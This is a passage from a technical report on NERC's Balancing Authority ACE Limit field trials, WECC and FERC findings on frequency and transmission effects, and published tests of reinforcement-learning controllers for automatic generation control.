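NERC began testing the BAAL in the Eastern Interconnection in July 2005, eleven years before it became mandatory. Small groups of authorities joined first, according to NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Proof-of-Concept Field Trial*. By April 2008 the participants served about half of the Interconnection's load and included PJM, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Southern Company. NERC waived CPS2 for them but still held them to CPS1 and the disturbance standard. The trial's trigger limits were 59.95 and 60.05 Hz, slightly closer to the scheduled frequency than today's, so its ACE limits were about 14 percent smaller.

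NERC required each applicant to supply at least a month of historical one-minute data, confirm that it had trained its operators on the new display, and show that it could go back to CPS2. After joining, an authority had to explain any period of more than 20 minutes outside the limit. Its reliability coordinator could order it to reduce ACE immediately.

By April 2008, reliability coordinators had attributed no transmission overload or other reliability problem to the trial. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such problems are hard to trace. A 200 MW shortage in one area changes flows on many lines, so an operator who sees an overloaded line may have no easy way to tell whose ACE contributed to it.

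Later comments to FERC also favoured the eastern trial. A group of grid operators reported that manual time error corrections had become less frequent during the trial. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities, said about two-thirds of the Interconnection had participated without problems. FERC replied that fewer than 20 percent of eastern authorities had taken part. Both figures can be right, because the participants included some of the largest authorities. Smaller authorities had much less experience of the new limit.

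### The western trial

The western trial began on 1 March 2010 with 21 authorities and grew to 27, which served about 90 percent of the Interconnection's load. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the regional entity, monitored the trial, and its *NERC Reliability-Based Control Field Trial Draft Report* (2015) covers four years of results.

Participants had to calculate and monitor their BAAL. WECC encouraged but did not require them to modify their AGC algorithms to respond to it. Some authorities may have retuned AGC, while others may only have given their operators a new limit to monitor, so the results do not isolate the effect of new control software.

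Participants also added a restriction that BAL-001-2 does not contain. The BAAL grows without limit as frequency approaches schedule, and they worried about the effect on transmission flows. They capped it at a multiple of L10 and changed the multiple three times:

| Period | Cap on the BAAL | Cap for an authority with an L10 of 118 MW |
|---|---|---|
| March to October 2010 | 2 × L10 | 236 MW |
| November 2010 to March 2011 | 4 × L10 | 472 MW |
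| April 2011 to February 2013 | 100 × L10 | 11,800 MW |
| From March 2013 | 4 × L10 | 472 MW |

The authority in the last column, one of WECC's examples, has a B of −489 MW per 0.1 Hz. With the cap at 472 MW, its BAAL was the tighter limit only when frequency was more than about 0.048 Hz from schedule, which was rare. So for large authorities, roughly half of the trial tested a wider fixed limit. Only the 23 months when the cap was effectively removed resembled the rule that FERC later approved.

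### Frequency became less steady

WECC measured frequency error in millihertz (mHz), or thousandths of a hertz. It also counted manual time error corrections, in which operators shift the scheduled frequency slightly until clocks that count grid cycles show the right time again.

| Year | One-minute frequency error (mHz) | One-hour frequency error (mHz) | Manual time corrections | Hours of correction |
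|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10 | 5 | 74 | 424 |
| 2010 | 14 | 8 | 106 | 608 |
| 2011 | 15 | 10 | 160 | 1,037 |
| 2012 | 17 | 10 | 173 | 1,108 |
| 2013 | 18 | 11 | 178 | 1,053 |

The one-minute error nearly doubled but stayed below the western epsilon 1 of 22.8 mHz. The largest increase was between 2009 and 2010, and WECC saw the error rise immediately after the trial began in March. The error had nearly levelled off by 2012.

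Participants' CPS1 and CPS2 scores fell over the same period. The fall in CPS1 follows from the frequency data, because the bias-weighted average of all CPS1 scores depends almost entirely on frequency. A frequency error of 10 mHz corresponds to an average score of about 181 percent, and an error of 18 mHz to about 138 percent. Authorities on average still scored comfortably above the 100 percent pass mark, but their margin was about half what it had been in 2009.

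The ten-minute and hourly averages look worse. If errors in successive minutes were independent, a one-minute error of 18 mHz would shrink to about 6 mHz over ten minutes and 2 mHz over an hour, but WECC measured 15 and 11 mHz. Frequency must have stayed high or low for long stretches. It already did so to a lesser degree in 2009, when the ten-minute error was 8 mHz. NERC's method of deriving epsilon 1 implies a ten-minute target of about 7.2 mHz in the West, so by 2013 the ten-minute error was about twice the target. CPS2 was built around the ten-minute target, and neither remaining test includes one.

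Clocks also needed more correction because frequency stayed slightly off schedule for long stretches. An hour at 11 mHz below schedule puts them about two-thirds of a second behind. Manual corrections averaged 100 a year from 2006 to 2010 and 170 a year from 2011 to 2013. The time they corrected rose by about 50 percent, from 565 seconds a year to 850, if the earlier average is calculated from the yearly figures. WECC's summary gives that average as 441 seconds, which would make the rise 93 percent.

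The timing suggests that the trial caused much of the change in frequency, but the data cannot prove it. All authorities in an Interconnection share one frequency, so there was no control group. WECC's frequency comparison includes only one year from before the trial, and WECC called that year's time corrections somewhat anomalous. Western authorities also came under a new standard for automatic time error correction in July 2009. Time corrections did not rise above their usual level until 2011. WECC linked that rise to more active participation, but the rise also coincided with the removal of the cap.

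Frequency was also less steady partly by design. The new rule let authorities leave errors uncorrected while frequency was close to schedule, so frequency could drift further. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much wear the authorities avoided and how much reserve capacity they freed, and none of WECC's six evaluation criteria measured either.

The trial is evidence that regulators can influence control through an outcome standard, without specifying an algorithm. NERC changed what it enforced, and the behaviour of the whole Interconnection appears to have shifted even though WECC left AGC software to the participants. A badly chosen measure can therefore do widespread harm.

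### WECC's tenfold error in the new limits

WECC compared L10 with the BAAL for four authorities of different sizes, but the BAAL values it printed are about ten times too small. The formula in BAL-001-2 multiplies B by 10 to convert it to megawatts per hertz, and the table omits that step. Western trigger limits lie 0.0684 Hz from schedule, so the correct limit is

10 × (size of B) × 0.0684² ÷ (size of frequency error).

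This comes to 46.8 times the bias at a frequency error of 0.001 Hz and 2.34 times the bias at 0.02 Hz. WECC used multiples of 4.62 and 0.23 at the same errors.

| B (MW per 0.1 Hz) | L10 (MW) | BAAL at 0.001 Hz, printed (MW) | BAAL at 0.001 Hz, correct (MW) | BAAL at 0.02 Hz, printed (MW) | BAAL at 0.02 Hz, correct (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −489 | 118 | 2,261 | 22,878 | 113 | 1,144 |
| −67 | 44 | 310 | 3,135 | 15 | 157 |
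| −27 | 28 | 125 | 1,263 | 6 | 63 |
| −2 | 8 | 9 | 94 | 0.5 | 4.7 |

Another of WECC's results supports the correction. WECC counted how often an authority's BAAL was tighter than its L10. This was the case in 45 to 47 percent of minutes for authorities with a bias of up to 5 MW per 0.1 Hz, and in 0 percent for those with a bias between 50 and 500. On the printed values, BAAL would have been tighter for an authority with a bias of 489 whenever frequency was more than 0.019 Hz from schedule. If frequency errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 18 mHz, that would happen in more than a quarter of all minutes. On the correct values, the frequency error would have to reach 0.19 Hz, far beyond the trigger limits, so a count of 0 percent makes sense. The error therefore seems to affect only the printed comparison, not the count.

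The correction changes two of WECC's conclusions. At a frequency error of 0.02 Hz, a large authority's BAAL was nearly ten times its L10, not about equal to it as WECC wrote, so the new rule relaxed control by large authorities much more than the table indicates. For the smallest authority in the table, the correct limit is about 1.4 MW even when frequency reaches a trigger limit. WECC had warned that very small authorities would face limits of less than 1 MW, too fine for AGC to follow.

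WECC was right that the BAAL is relatively harder on small authorities, because it rises in proportion to bias, while L10 rises with the square root of bias. In the table, L10 is about a quarter of the largest authority's bias and four times the smallest authority's.

### Larger errors and overloaded paths

An authority that runs short draws power from its neighbours over every available route, and no schedule reserves room for that power. CPS1 and the BAAL do not measure its effect on transmission lines. An ACE that is harmless to frequency can therefore still help push a line past its system operating limit, the most power operators may let it carry.

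WECC analysed 19 cases between March 2013 and April 2014 in which flow exceeded an operating limit for at least five minutes. To estimate how much ACE contributed, it multiplied each authority's unscheduled interchange by a factor for its location and added the results. Suppose a path has a limit of 1,000 MW and carries 900 MW of scheduled power, 70 MW of other unscheduled flow and 50 MW due to ACE, for a total of 1,020 MW. Neither unscheduled part alone would have pushed the flow over the limit, and WECC would attribute the overload to both.

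A related study covered 40 episodes in 2012 and 2013 when unscheduled flow loaded a path above 95 percent of its limit. Of these, 28 were on the California–Oregon Intertie and 12 on two other western paths. WECC could assign more than one cause to an event, so some columns add up to slightly more than the number of events.

| Cause | 19 limit exceedances | 28 events on the California–Oregon Intertie | 12 events on two other paths |
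|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| ACE together with other unscheduled flow | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Other unscheduled flow | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Increase in schedules | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sudden reduction in the path's limit | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong operation of a flow-control device | 1 | not listed | not listed |

WECC concludes that larger ACE values contributed to about 33 percent of operating-limit exceedances and were a major cause of about 17 percent. These percentages do not match its table of 19 events, in which ACE was the main cause of four (21 percent) and played some part in five (26 percent). With so few events, one or two more would noticeably change any of these percentages.

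When the events occurred matters more than the discrepancy. All 19 exceedances occurred after participants had restored the cap of four times L10, so the sample may not reflect the effect of the uncapped rule. Most of the intertie events came from the months without an effective cap, and ACE contributed to as many as 22 of those 28. But WECC staff chose the 2012 events to cover a wide range of conditions, so they do not show how common such events were.

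Neither sample includes events from before the trial, so WECC could not say how many would have happened under CPS2. It noted that ACE could also contribute substantially to unscheduled flow under CPS2, which did not hold ACE within L10 at all times. The number of hours in which operators used phase shifters, devices that redirect power between lines, rose sharply on one path in 2011 and on the intertie in 2012. Both increases coincided with the removal of the cap, but each lasted only one year, and WECC thought other causes were more likely.

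According to WECC's records, reducing ACE helped operators end 11 of the 19 overloads. In five, the reliability coordinator asked a balancing authority to bring its ACE below L10, the old fixed limit, as an emergency measure.

Few authorities broke the new limit. WECC recorded 23 BAAL violations in 2011, eight in 2012 and seven in 2013. Participants blamed sudden changes in wind generation, slow thermal plants and extreme weather, among other causes. One authority reported having too much power in the hour before the morning ramp, because it kept many generators running at minimum output to be ready for a large increase in demand and scheduled exports. If frequency was also high, its limit shrank and it could not reduce output quickly enough. A better feedback rule would not have helped much, because the plants had no room to go lower. The authority needed to commit its plants differently,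 which is a dispatch decision.

### The dispute over leaning on the grid

When FERC proposed to approve BAL-001-2, Powerex, a power marketer, argued that a balancing authority with commercial interests could profit from the rule by deliberately controlling its imbalances less tightly and relying on the grid to cover the difference. The resulting unscheduled flow would use up transmission capacity on neighbouring systems, so operators might have to curtail customers who had paid for that capacity.

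The corrected limits are wide. At 59.99 Hz, the western authority with a bias of −489 MW per 0.1 Hz may be short by up to 2,288 MW, so a deliberate shortage of 300 MW would be far inside the limit. Each minute of that shortage would score about 82 percent on CPS1, slightly below the pass mark, but an authority with a good average could have many such minutes and still pass. Under CPS2, the same shortage would have exceeded the authority's L10 of 118 MW and counted towards the 72 hours a month it was allowed outside that limit.

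Powerex asked FERC for guidance on deliberate imbalances, for disclosure of authorities' ACE and BAAL values, and for safeguards to make authorities reduce ACE before anyone curtailed transmission customers. Tri-State, a western power supplier, agreed.

NERC replied that the fears about unscheduled flow were speculative. It said that the trial had produced no positive evidence that the BAAL caused large ACE swings that led to exceedances, and that lines could exceed their limits even when ACE was zero. It opposed the detailed report FERC had proposed but offered to count exceedances that occurred while an authority's ACE was within its BAAL.

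NERC is right that most of the 19 exceedances WECC studied had other main causes, but ACE was still the main cause of four, so the concern remains. Those four do not support Powerex's accusation of deliberate conduct, since a failed plant or a poor wind forecast can also give an authority a large ACE.

In Order No. 810, published in April 2015, FERC found no support in the record for the claim that authorities had deliberately leaned on the grid during the trial, and called Powerex's assertions largely speculative. Powerex had submitted an analysis of flows on the California–Oregon Intertie, but WECC staff concluded that it rested on incorrect assumptions and greatly overestimated the effect of the new limit. Powerex also cited a rise in curtailments on a transmission path in Wyoming and Colorado. FERC answered that outages at the San Onofre nuclear plant, poor hydroelectric conditions in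 Northern California and other outages might have contributed.

FERC accepted NERC's position only in part. It found that the field trial had shown a clear potential for the BAAL to cause unscheduled flows that could lead to exceedances, and that the trial report had not ruled out large ACE swings as a cause. It approved the standard but ordered NERC to analyse two years of experience and report within 90 days after that period. If exceedances became evident sooner, NERC had to report them and recommend remedies without waiting.

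The same uncertainty led FERC to reject Powerex's safeguards and to require further study. FERC also invited Powerex to report specific cases of deliberate misconduct and told NERC to give FERC's staff the underlying data on request. This was a reasonable response to an unproven charge, but it left outsiders in a difficult position. A transmission customer without ACE data could see that an operator had curtailed its schedule, but it would struggle to show whose imbalance had contributed, let alone whether anyone had intended it.

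FERC also rejected a request to loosen the limit. NaturEner, whose western balancing authority took part in the trial, wanted 60 minutes instead of 30 so that authorities would have time to buy or sell power in the market. FERC accepted the drafting team's reasoning for 30 minutes, which was based on the time operators get to correct an exceedance of an interconnection reliability operating limit, a more serious limit that protects the wider grid against instability or cascading outages.

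### After enforcement began

On 1 October 2018, 27 months after the BAAL became mandatory, NERC submitted the report FERC had ordered, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham's notice *NERC Submits Informational Filing Regarding Reliability Standard BAL-001-2*.

According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), one organisation found in late 2018 that its operators could not always tell when certain overloads counted as exceedances of an interconnection reliability operating limit. After it improved its tools, the number of exceedances in the Eastern and Quebec Interconnections reached a record 38 in 2019. Earlier counts may therefore have been too low because operators did not recognise some exceedances.

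The number has since fallen considerably. In 2024 the Eastern and Quebec Interconnections together had one exceedance that lasted more than ten minutes, compared with a five-year average of 12, and the Western and Texas Interconnections reported none. NERC attributes much of the decline to work by the organisation that had improved its tracking. These figures exclude exceedances of ordinary system operating limits, the type that made up the western sample of 19 events.

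NERC's 2025 report does not include CPS1 or the BAAL among its reliability metrics, but it rates primary frequency response as stable or improving in all four Interconnections. The response met the Interconnection's obligation in every 2024 event. In the West, the number of valid events fell from 43 in 2021 to 15 in 2024, so NERC had fewer to judge by there. NERC regards the decline as a good sign and suggests that batteries and the retirement of large plants may explain it.

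The 2026 edition describes a growing problem with the resources AGC depends on. According to Utility Dive, NERC found that the forced outage rate of conventional plants reached 9.2 percent in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8 percent before, and that this was shrinking deployable reserves. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC also recommended specific, measurable indicators of generation performance. An authority with fewer working plants could score worse under any controller, so anyone using its ACE record to judge a controller would also need to look at its outages.

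WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) tracks the average number of minutes authorities in the West spend outside the BAAL and the average number of runs outside it that last longer than 20 minutes. Both were at record lows in the fourth quarter of 2025. WECC concludes that authorities have become more effective at controlling frequency. Other things that steady frequency, such as batteries that respond automatically, could also have contributed, because steadier frequency widens every authority's limit even if AGC doesn't change.

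In the same quarter, Wyoming and South Dakota had a major loss of generation and load. Frequency was unstable for 12 minutes and ranged from 59.83 to 60.08 Hz, beyond both western trigger limits (59.9316 and 60.0684 Hz). If schedules and meters were accurate, at least one authority must have been outside its BAAL whenever frequency was beyond those limits. But 12 minutes is too short to violate the 30-minute rule or to count among WECC's runs of more than 20 minutes.

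## What learned controllers have been built for AGC, and how do they score?

Researchers have trained controllers for automatic generation control (AGC) since the 1990s, nearly always in simulation. In published tests, these usually beat the controllers their designers compare them with. But the tests are too short and too simplified to show how any of these controllers would score over a year on CPS1 or the Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL). Grid operators describe using machine learning to make forecasts and find errors in data, but not to send set points to plants.

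### How a controller learns to balance an area

To apply reinforcement learning to AGC, engineers define a state, an action and a reward. The state is what the controller can observe, such as ACE and frequency. The action is what it can change, such as the area's total correction or each plant's set point. The reward is a number the controller receives after each action, and training adjusts the controller to maximize its total reward over time.

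*Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost Efficient Distributed Load Frequency Control* (Rozada, Apostolopoulou and Alonso, 2020) describes a system in which each generator has its own learned controller. (Research papers often call AGC "load frequency control".) Each controller takes the frequency error and its generator's current instruction as inputs, and raises or lowers that instruction. Its reward depends on frequency error and operating cost.

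The grid in this set-up is a simulator, which in its simplest form has two equations. One makes frequency rise or fall in proportion to the gap between turbine power and load. The other makes turbine power follow its instruction with a delay. At each step the controller reads the state and acts, the equations produce the next state, and the controller receives its reward. During training, a second network called a critic receives information from all the generators and estimates how good each action was. In operation, each controller uses only its own measurements, so no central computer is needed.

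An older method, Q-learning, shows the learning step most clearly. The controller stores an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After each step it updates the estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Frequency Control Strategy Based on Reinforcement Learning*, set α to 0.01 and γ to 0.9. With these values, if the old Q is −5, the reward is −2 and the best Q in the next state is −1, the new Q is −4.979. Each trial changes the estimate very little, so the controller needs many trials, including some of bad actions. No operator would allow that on a live grid, so training takes place in simulation or on stored records.

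With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward 44 steps away carries about 1 percent of the weight of an immediate one. If AGC acts every four seconds, rewards more than three minutes ahead have almost no weight. CPS1, by contrast, weights every valid minute in 12 months equally.

### What the reward teaches

A reward built from ACE, frequency error and control effort could take this form, with illustrative scales:

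reward = −[(ACE ÷ 50 MW)² + (frequency error ÷ 0.018 Hz)² + (change in set points ÷ 20 MW)²]

The third term discourages the controller from responding to brief errors. Suppose ACE is −50 MW and the controller orders 20 MW more from plants that respond at once. The order lowers the reward by 1 point, and the smaller ACE raises it by 0.64 points per cycle. The order therefore produces a net gain after two cycles if the error persists, but a net loss if the error disappears after one. A controller trained on this reward can learn to ignore brief swings, as the filter in conventional AGC does.

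A reward built from CPS1 is the minute score itself:

reward = 2 − (ACE ÷ (−10 × B)) × frequency error ÷ (epsilon 1)²

If each step lasts a minute, the average reward over a year, multiplied by 100, is the authority's CPS1. The table shows both rewards for the eastern authority from earlier sections, which has a B of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz. It leaves out the penalty for changing set points.

| Frequency (Hz) | ACE (MW) | ACE-based reward | CPS1 reward |
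|---|---|---|---|
| 59.98 | −50 | −2.23 | −1.09 |
| 59.98 | −30 | −1.59 | 0.15 |
| 60.02 | −50 | −2.23 | 5.09 |
| 60.02 | −30 | −1.59 | 3.85 |

The ACE-based reward favours cutting the shortage whether frequency is high or low, while the CPS1 reward favours it only when frequency is low. The CPS1 reward has no upper limit, which a controller could exploit, and it includes no penalty for changing plants' output unless the designer adds one.

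Small changes to the formula can remove this difference. Zhang and colleagues based their reward on CPS1, but used its squared distance from a target of 200 percent. The table's two minutes with a 50 MW shortage are both 309 percentage points from that target, so the harmful minute and the helpful one get the same penalty. This reward pushes ACE towards zero whatever its sign, though only weakly when frequency is close to schedule.

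Zhang and colleagues combined it with a second reward, minus the squared difference between ACE and the BAAL. As printed, this reward is highest when ACE equals the BAAL, so it would push a small ACE out towards the limit. An engineer could spot both problems from the formulas, without examining the trained controller.

Other designers add goals that NERC does not score. *Automatic Generation Control for Distributed Multi-Region Interconnected Power System with Function Approximation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives equal weight to squared ACE and a measure of carbon emissions. Because only ACE is squared, emissions matter most when ACE is small.

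*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) penalises the sizes of the frequency error and ACE with a weight of 1 each, generating cost with a weight of 0.1, and overloaded lines and out-of-range voltages, taken together, with a weight of 10. Shamseldein chose these weights so that frequency control would outweigh cost. In the units he lists, however, ACE averages well under 1 MW in his tests while the cost is millions of dollars, so cost would dominate unless he rescaled the terms first.

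### From steam valves to CPS scores

*Application of neural networks to load-frequency control in power systems* (Beaufays, Abdel-Magid and Widrow, 1994) describes one of the earliest examples, a neural network trained to operate the steam valve of a turbine that drove a single generator. When demand changed, the network brought frequency back to its normal value. It did work that is now divided between a governor and AGC.

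Later researchers trained controllers on NERC's scores. Much of this work comes from China, where CPS1 is the most widely used of NERC's balancing measures, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Q-learning based dynamic optimal CPS control methodology for interconnected power systems* uses CPS values directly as rewards.

The next step was to reduce the controller's commands to plants. *Stochastic Optimal CPS Relaxed Control Methodology for Interconnected Power Systems* (2010) argues that NERC introduced CPS partly to relax the demands on plants. A controller that only maximises the score gives up that benefit. In *Stochastic optimal relaxed automatic generation control in non-Markov environment* (2011), the reward is therefore a weighted sum of CPS performance and relaxation, and the controller's inputs are moving averages of CPS1 and ACE. In simulations, the controller sent plants fewer "raise"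 and "lower" pulses and reversed direction less often, while still complying with CPS. Operators could change the balance between the two goals while the controller was running.

The 2011 design also had to deal with the slow response of thermal plants. By the time ACE improves, the controller has taken several more actions, and basic Q-learning gives most of the credit to the latest one. The paper's variant, Q(λ), passes part of the credit back to earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a decay factor of 0.95, an action ten steps earlier gets about a fifth as much credit as the latest one.

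*R(λ) imitation learning for automatic generation control of interconnected power grids* (2012) removes the discount factor. Its controller maximises the long-term average reward, which matches how CPS1 works. The controller first learns by imitating the existing AGC, so its designers did not need an accurate grid model for that stage of training. Imitation also gives a utility a reasonable starting point, because operators already know the behaviour.

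These papers support one argument for outcome standards. NERC published a formula and left the method open, and engineers used that freedom to reduce wear on plants. But they showed this benefit only in simulation, and at a time when CPS still included CPS2, which has since been retired.

### CPS1 alone was not enough

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a controller trained on CPS1 would also stay within the BAAL. One controller learned from CPS1 only, and three learned from both measures. The model had two identical areas, each with a base capacity of 1,000 MW. They trained the controllers on a 100 MW wave in demand that repeated every 20 minutes for about five and a half hours, then tested them on a random disturbance with the same size and period.

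| Controller | Frequency error (Hz) | CPS1 (percent) | BAAL (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS1 only | 0.0143 | 196 | 86.4 |
| Both, with coordinated Q values | 0.0132 | 197 | 96.2 |
| Both, with a shared reward | 0.0129 | 199 | 97.2 |
| Both, with a shared reward and wider search | 0.0064 | 200 | 98.5 |

The CPS1 scores are almost identical and the BAAL scores are not, as one would expect when a controller trains only on an average.

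However, NERC's standard has no BAAL percentage. If the last column shows the share of time within the limit, even the best controller would be outside it 1.5 percent of the time, or about 131 hours a year. Compliance with BAL-001-2 would depend on how long each continuous period outside the limit lasted, which the percentage does not show. The table also gives only one CPS1 score per controller, although the model has two areas and raising one area's score can lower the other's.

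All four controllers in the comparison used reinforcement learning. The results show which reward worked best, but not whether any controller improved on a conventional proportional-integral rule.

### A test on the East China grid

In *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied a much larger network, the East China grid. Two of the four researchers worked at the East China branch of State Grid, China's main grid company. When the grid suddenly loses some of its power supply, its five provincial areas share the shortage in preset proportions. This restores frequency but often overloads the lines between areas. The researchers trained a controller to choose the proportions case by case and built a limit on line overloads into the training.

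The operating data ran from May to August 2021 and covered 4,463 connection points, 579 generators and 49 key links between areas. Varying demand by up to 10 percent and simulating failures of two large direct-current lines produced 120,000 cases, 100,000 for training and 20,000 for testing. The controller was trained five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training.

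All five versions solved the frequency problem in every test case. Two also avoided every line overload, while the other three left overloads in 68, 86 and 16 cases. The worst version succeeded in 99.57 percent of cases. Decisions took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

This is strong evidence that a learned controller can handle a network of realistic size, and it covers line limits, which CPS1 and the BAAL don't measure. But each case was a snapshot of the grid after a sudden loss, so the controller did not have to follow demand from minute to minute. The test cases also came from the same four months as the training cases. A winter peak or a new transmission line would be a harder test.

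### Recent designs

In *Quantum-Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Frequency Regulation Enhancement*, Masoumi and Korkali (2025) trained a controller that used simulated or real quantum circuits in place of ordinary neural networks. They tested it on a standard grid model with 14 connection points and five generators, where demand at one point jumped by 60 percent after one second. The controller took the generators' frequencies as input and changed their set points. The better of two training methods kept frequency above 59.9 Hz.

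The two training methods differ only in how they calculate the circuit's gradients, so comparing them does not show that the controller beats conventional AGC. The 59.9 Hz mark is also lenient for secondary control, because it lies below the lower trigger limit of all four Interconnections.

*Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) more directly compares a learned controller with a conventional one. The baseline is a linear controller that restores frequency and settles at the cheapest division of output among generators, and the new design adds a learned, nonlinear part. Both were tested on a ten-generator network with simultaneous disturbances at five points. The learned version settled much faster, in about 4.4 time units instead of 7.1, and still reached the cheapest division of output. It also reduced the largest frequency deviation by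 about 6 percent and used about 8 percent less control effort. However, the test covered only one large shock, not the small, continuous swings that AGC mostly handles.

Shamseldein reports the most detailed recent test. His controller is a Decision Transformer, which uses the type of network found in language models and treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. He simulated 12 hours under a conventional proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, with random noise added to its actions. He labelled each step with the total reward that followed it, and trained the network to predict the next action from the previous 3.2 seconds of states, actions and labels. In operation, the network receives a label higher than most in the training data, which prompts it to produce better actions.

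A safety layer checks each proposal by estimating the resulting line flows and simulating the grid's frequency for one second. If either check fails, the PID controller acts instead.

The test network represents the northeastern United States and neighbouring areas with 140 connection points, 48 generators and 233 lines. Shamseldein replaced the 14 largest generators with wind turbines to reduce the energy stored in rotating machines. He ran 22 tests of 40 seconds each, 20 with random jumps in demand and two with more severe events.

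| Measure | PID | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated ACE per run (MW-seconds) | 0.26 | About 0 |
| Lowest frequency (Hz) | 59.407 | 59.407 |
| Damping ratio measured in the runs | 0.0051 | 0.0019 |
| Damping ratio calculated from a linear model | 0.0222 | 0.0098 |
| Generating cost (millions of dollars) | 11.47 | 11.69 |

Shamseldein reports that the learned controller cut accumulated ACE by more than 99 percent compared with a PID controller, but acknowledges that the percentage could mislead on its own. The PID controller accumulated only 0.26 MW-seconds of ACE over 40 seconds, an average error of about 6.5 kilowatts. A household's electric heating can draw more than that, so eliminating the error has no practical value on a regional grid. The simulator also forces supply to match demand at every step, which removes most of the problem that AGC exists to solve.

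The other measures do not favour the learned controller. The PID controller did better on both versions of the damping ratio, which shows how quickly power swings between regions die out. Shamseldein considers neither result conclusive, because the simulator restricts frequency and a linear model cannot represent the network's behaviour. Generating cost was 2 percent higher with the learned controller, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

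The frequency results also conflict. He reports that frequency never changed faster than 0.01 Hz per second. At that rate it could fall at most 0.4 Hz in 40 seconds, so a run that began at 60 Hz could not have reached 59.407 Hz.

### How often the safety layer took over

The most informative numbers in Shamseldein's paper show how often the PID controller had to replace the network.

| Network and conditions | Steps on which PID took over |
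|---|---|
| Main network, main test | 0.78 percent |
| Inertia reduction of 50 percent | 11.5 percent |
| Network retrained on all the data | 14 percent |
| Network retrained with other settings, at five control speeds | 95 to 100 percent |
| Original inertia, or a reduction of 15 percent | 99.9 percent |

The main network was trained on a grid with 30 percent less inertia than the original. It was nearly useless on the original grid, even though the extra inertia should make that grid easier to control. Takeovers also rose sharply when demand was 10 to 20 percent below normal. A real grid goes through such changes every day as demand falls at night and plants start and stop.

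Retraining also made a large difference. A second network, trained on the same data, needed the PID controller about 18 times as often as the first. The East China controllers varied much less, but some versions still left overloads that others avoided. Approving a training method or one trained network would therefore be little evidence of how the next version would perform.

The safety layer kept the simulated grid within its limits in all of these tests, which is reassuring for reliability but makes the scores harder to interpret. On the original grid, accumulated ACE was only 0.13 MW-seconds because the PID controller was active 99.9 percent of the time. A balancing authority with this design could get an excellent CPS1 score with almost no contribution from the learned part, so it would need to record which controller acted at each step.

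### What the comparisons leave out

None of these studies includes a test resembling a year under BAL-001-2. Shamseldein's 22 runs add up to less than 15 minutes, and each is shorter than a clock-minute, the smallest period that NERC scores. A run would have to last more than 30 minutes to show whether a controller could violate the BAAL, and at least 15 minutes to test the recovery deadline in BAL-002. Zhang and colleagues ran longer simulations, but with a disturbance of constant size and period.

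Computing time does not explain the short tests. A controller that decides every four seconds makes about 7.9 million decisions a year, which would take Shamseldein's network about 22 hours at roughly 10 milliseconds each. Simulating the grid for a year takes longer, but a simple model of a few areas would be enough to calculate CPS1. The harder part is finding realistic data for a year of demand, plant failures and neighbours' behaviour.

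Weak baselines are common too. The learned controllers in these studies were compared with each other, with a linear rule after one shock, or with a PID controller that had almost nothing to correct. *A Data-driven Nonlinear Recharge Controller for Energy Storage in Frequency Regulation* (2021) has a better setup. It builds its simulated AGC from the design manual of PJM, a large eastern grid operator, and reconstructs ACE from PJM's historical signals. It also adapts the conventional controllers to batteries by stopping their integral part from growing while a battery is at its limit. But the simulation leaves out frequency, so calculating a CPS1 score would require adding a frequency record.

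Simulated inputs are also cleaner and faster than real telemetry, which arrives every few seconds and not all at once. Shamseldein's network receives about 700 readings every tenth of a second, all from the same instant. Its memory of 3.2 seconds is shorter than one four-second scan. At the slowest control rate he tested, once a second, the safety layer almost always overrode a retrained network. He lists delayed, noisy and missing telemetry as future work. The scan-rate rule is in BAL-005-1, which allows six seconds, and the ACE limit is in BAL-001-2, but he cites BAL-003 for both and gives the telemetry limit as four seconds.

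His tests also barely cover transmission line failures. He tried to simulate the loss of 20 heavily loaded lines, but the power-flow software found a solution for only one. He attributes this to the test network, not to the controller. The software solved all 20 simulated generator losses, and frequency stayed at 60 Hz.

Most designs also assume that neighbouring areas follow fixed rules. In *Multi-Agent Correlated Equilibrium Q(λ) Learning for Coordinated Smart Generation Control*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2015) instead trained controllers for several areas together under CPS, seeking a set of strategies that coordinated the areas' actions. In a real Interconnection, however, separate organisations would train their controllers at different times and for different purposes. Each controller would change the pattern of frequency errors that the others had learned from. The areas could not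 all raise their CPS1 scores unless frequency became steadier.

Some learned controllers come with proofs of stability, but these proofs don't predict a CPS1 score. The results published so far make a reasonable case for longer trials, but they don't show that a learned controller would outperform a well-tuned conventional one under NERC's tests.

### What grid operators use now

ERCOT, the Texas balancing authority, coordinates about 1,250 generating units. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how ERCOT uses these tools and how it might use them later. ERCOT's uses fall well short of closed-loop control, in which software measures an error and adjusts plants without a person in between.

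Forecasting is the most advanced application. ERCOT has tools that predict how much energy batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, as well as the next day and week, and ERCOT updates them every hour. Each forecast averages the predictions of several models. Better forecasts can reduce the error left for AGC to correct, but the tools do not send instructions to power plants.

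A second tool looks for faulty data behind unusual market prices. ERCOT lists the tool among its current uses but was still developing it in August 2025. The existing method relies on fixed rules, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

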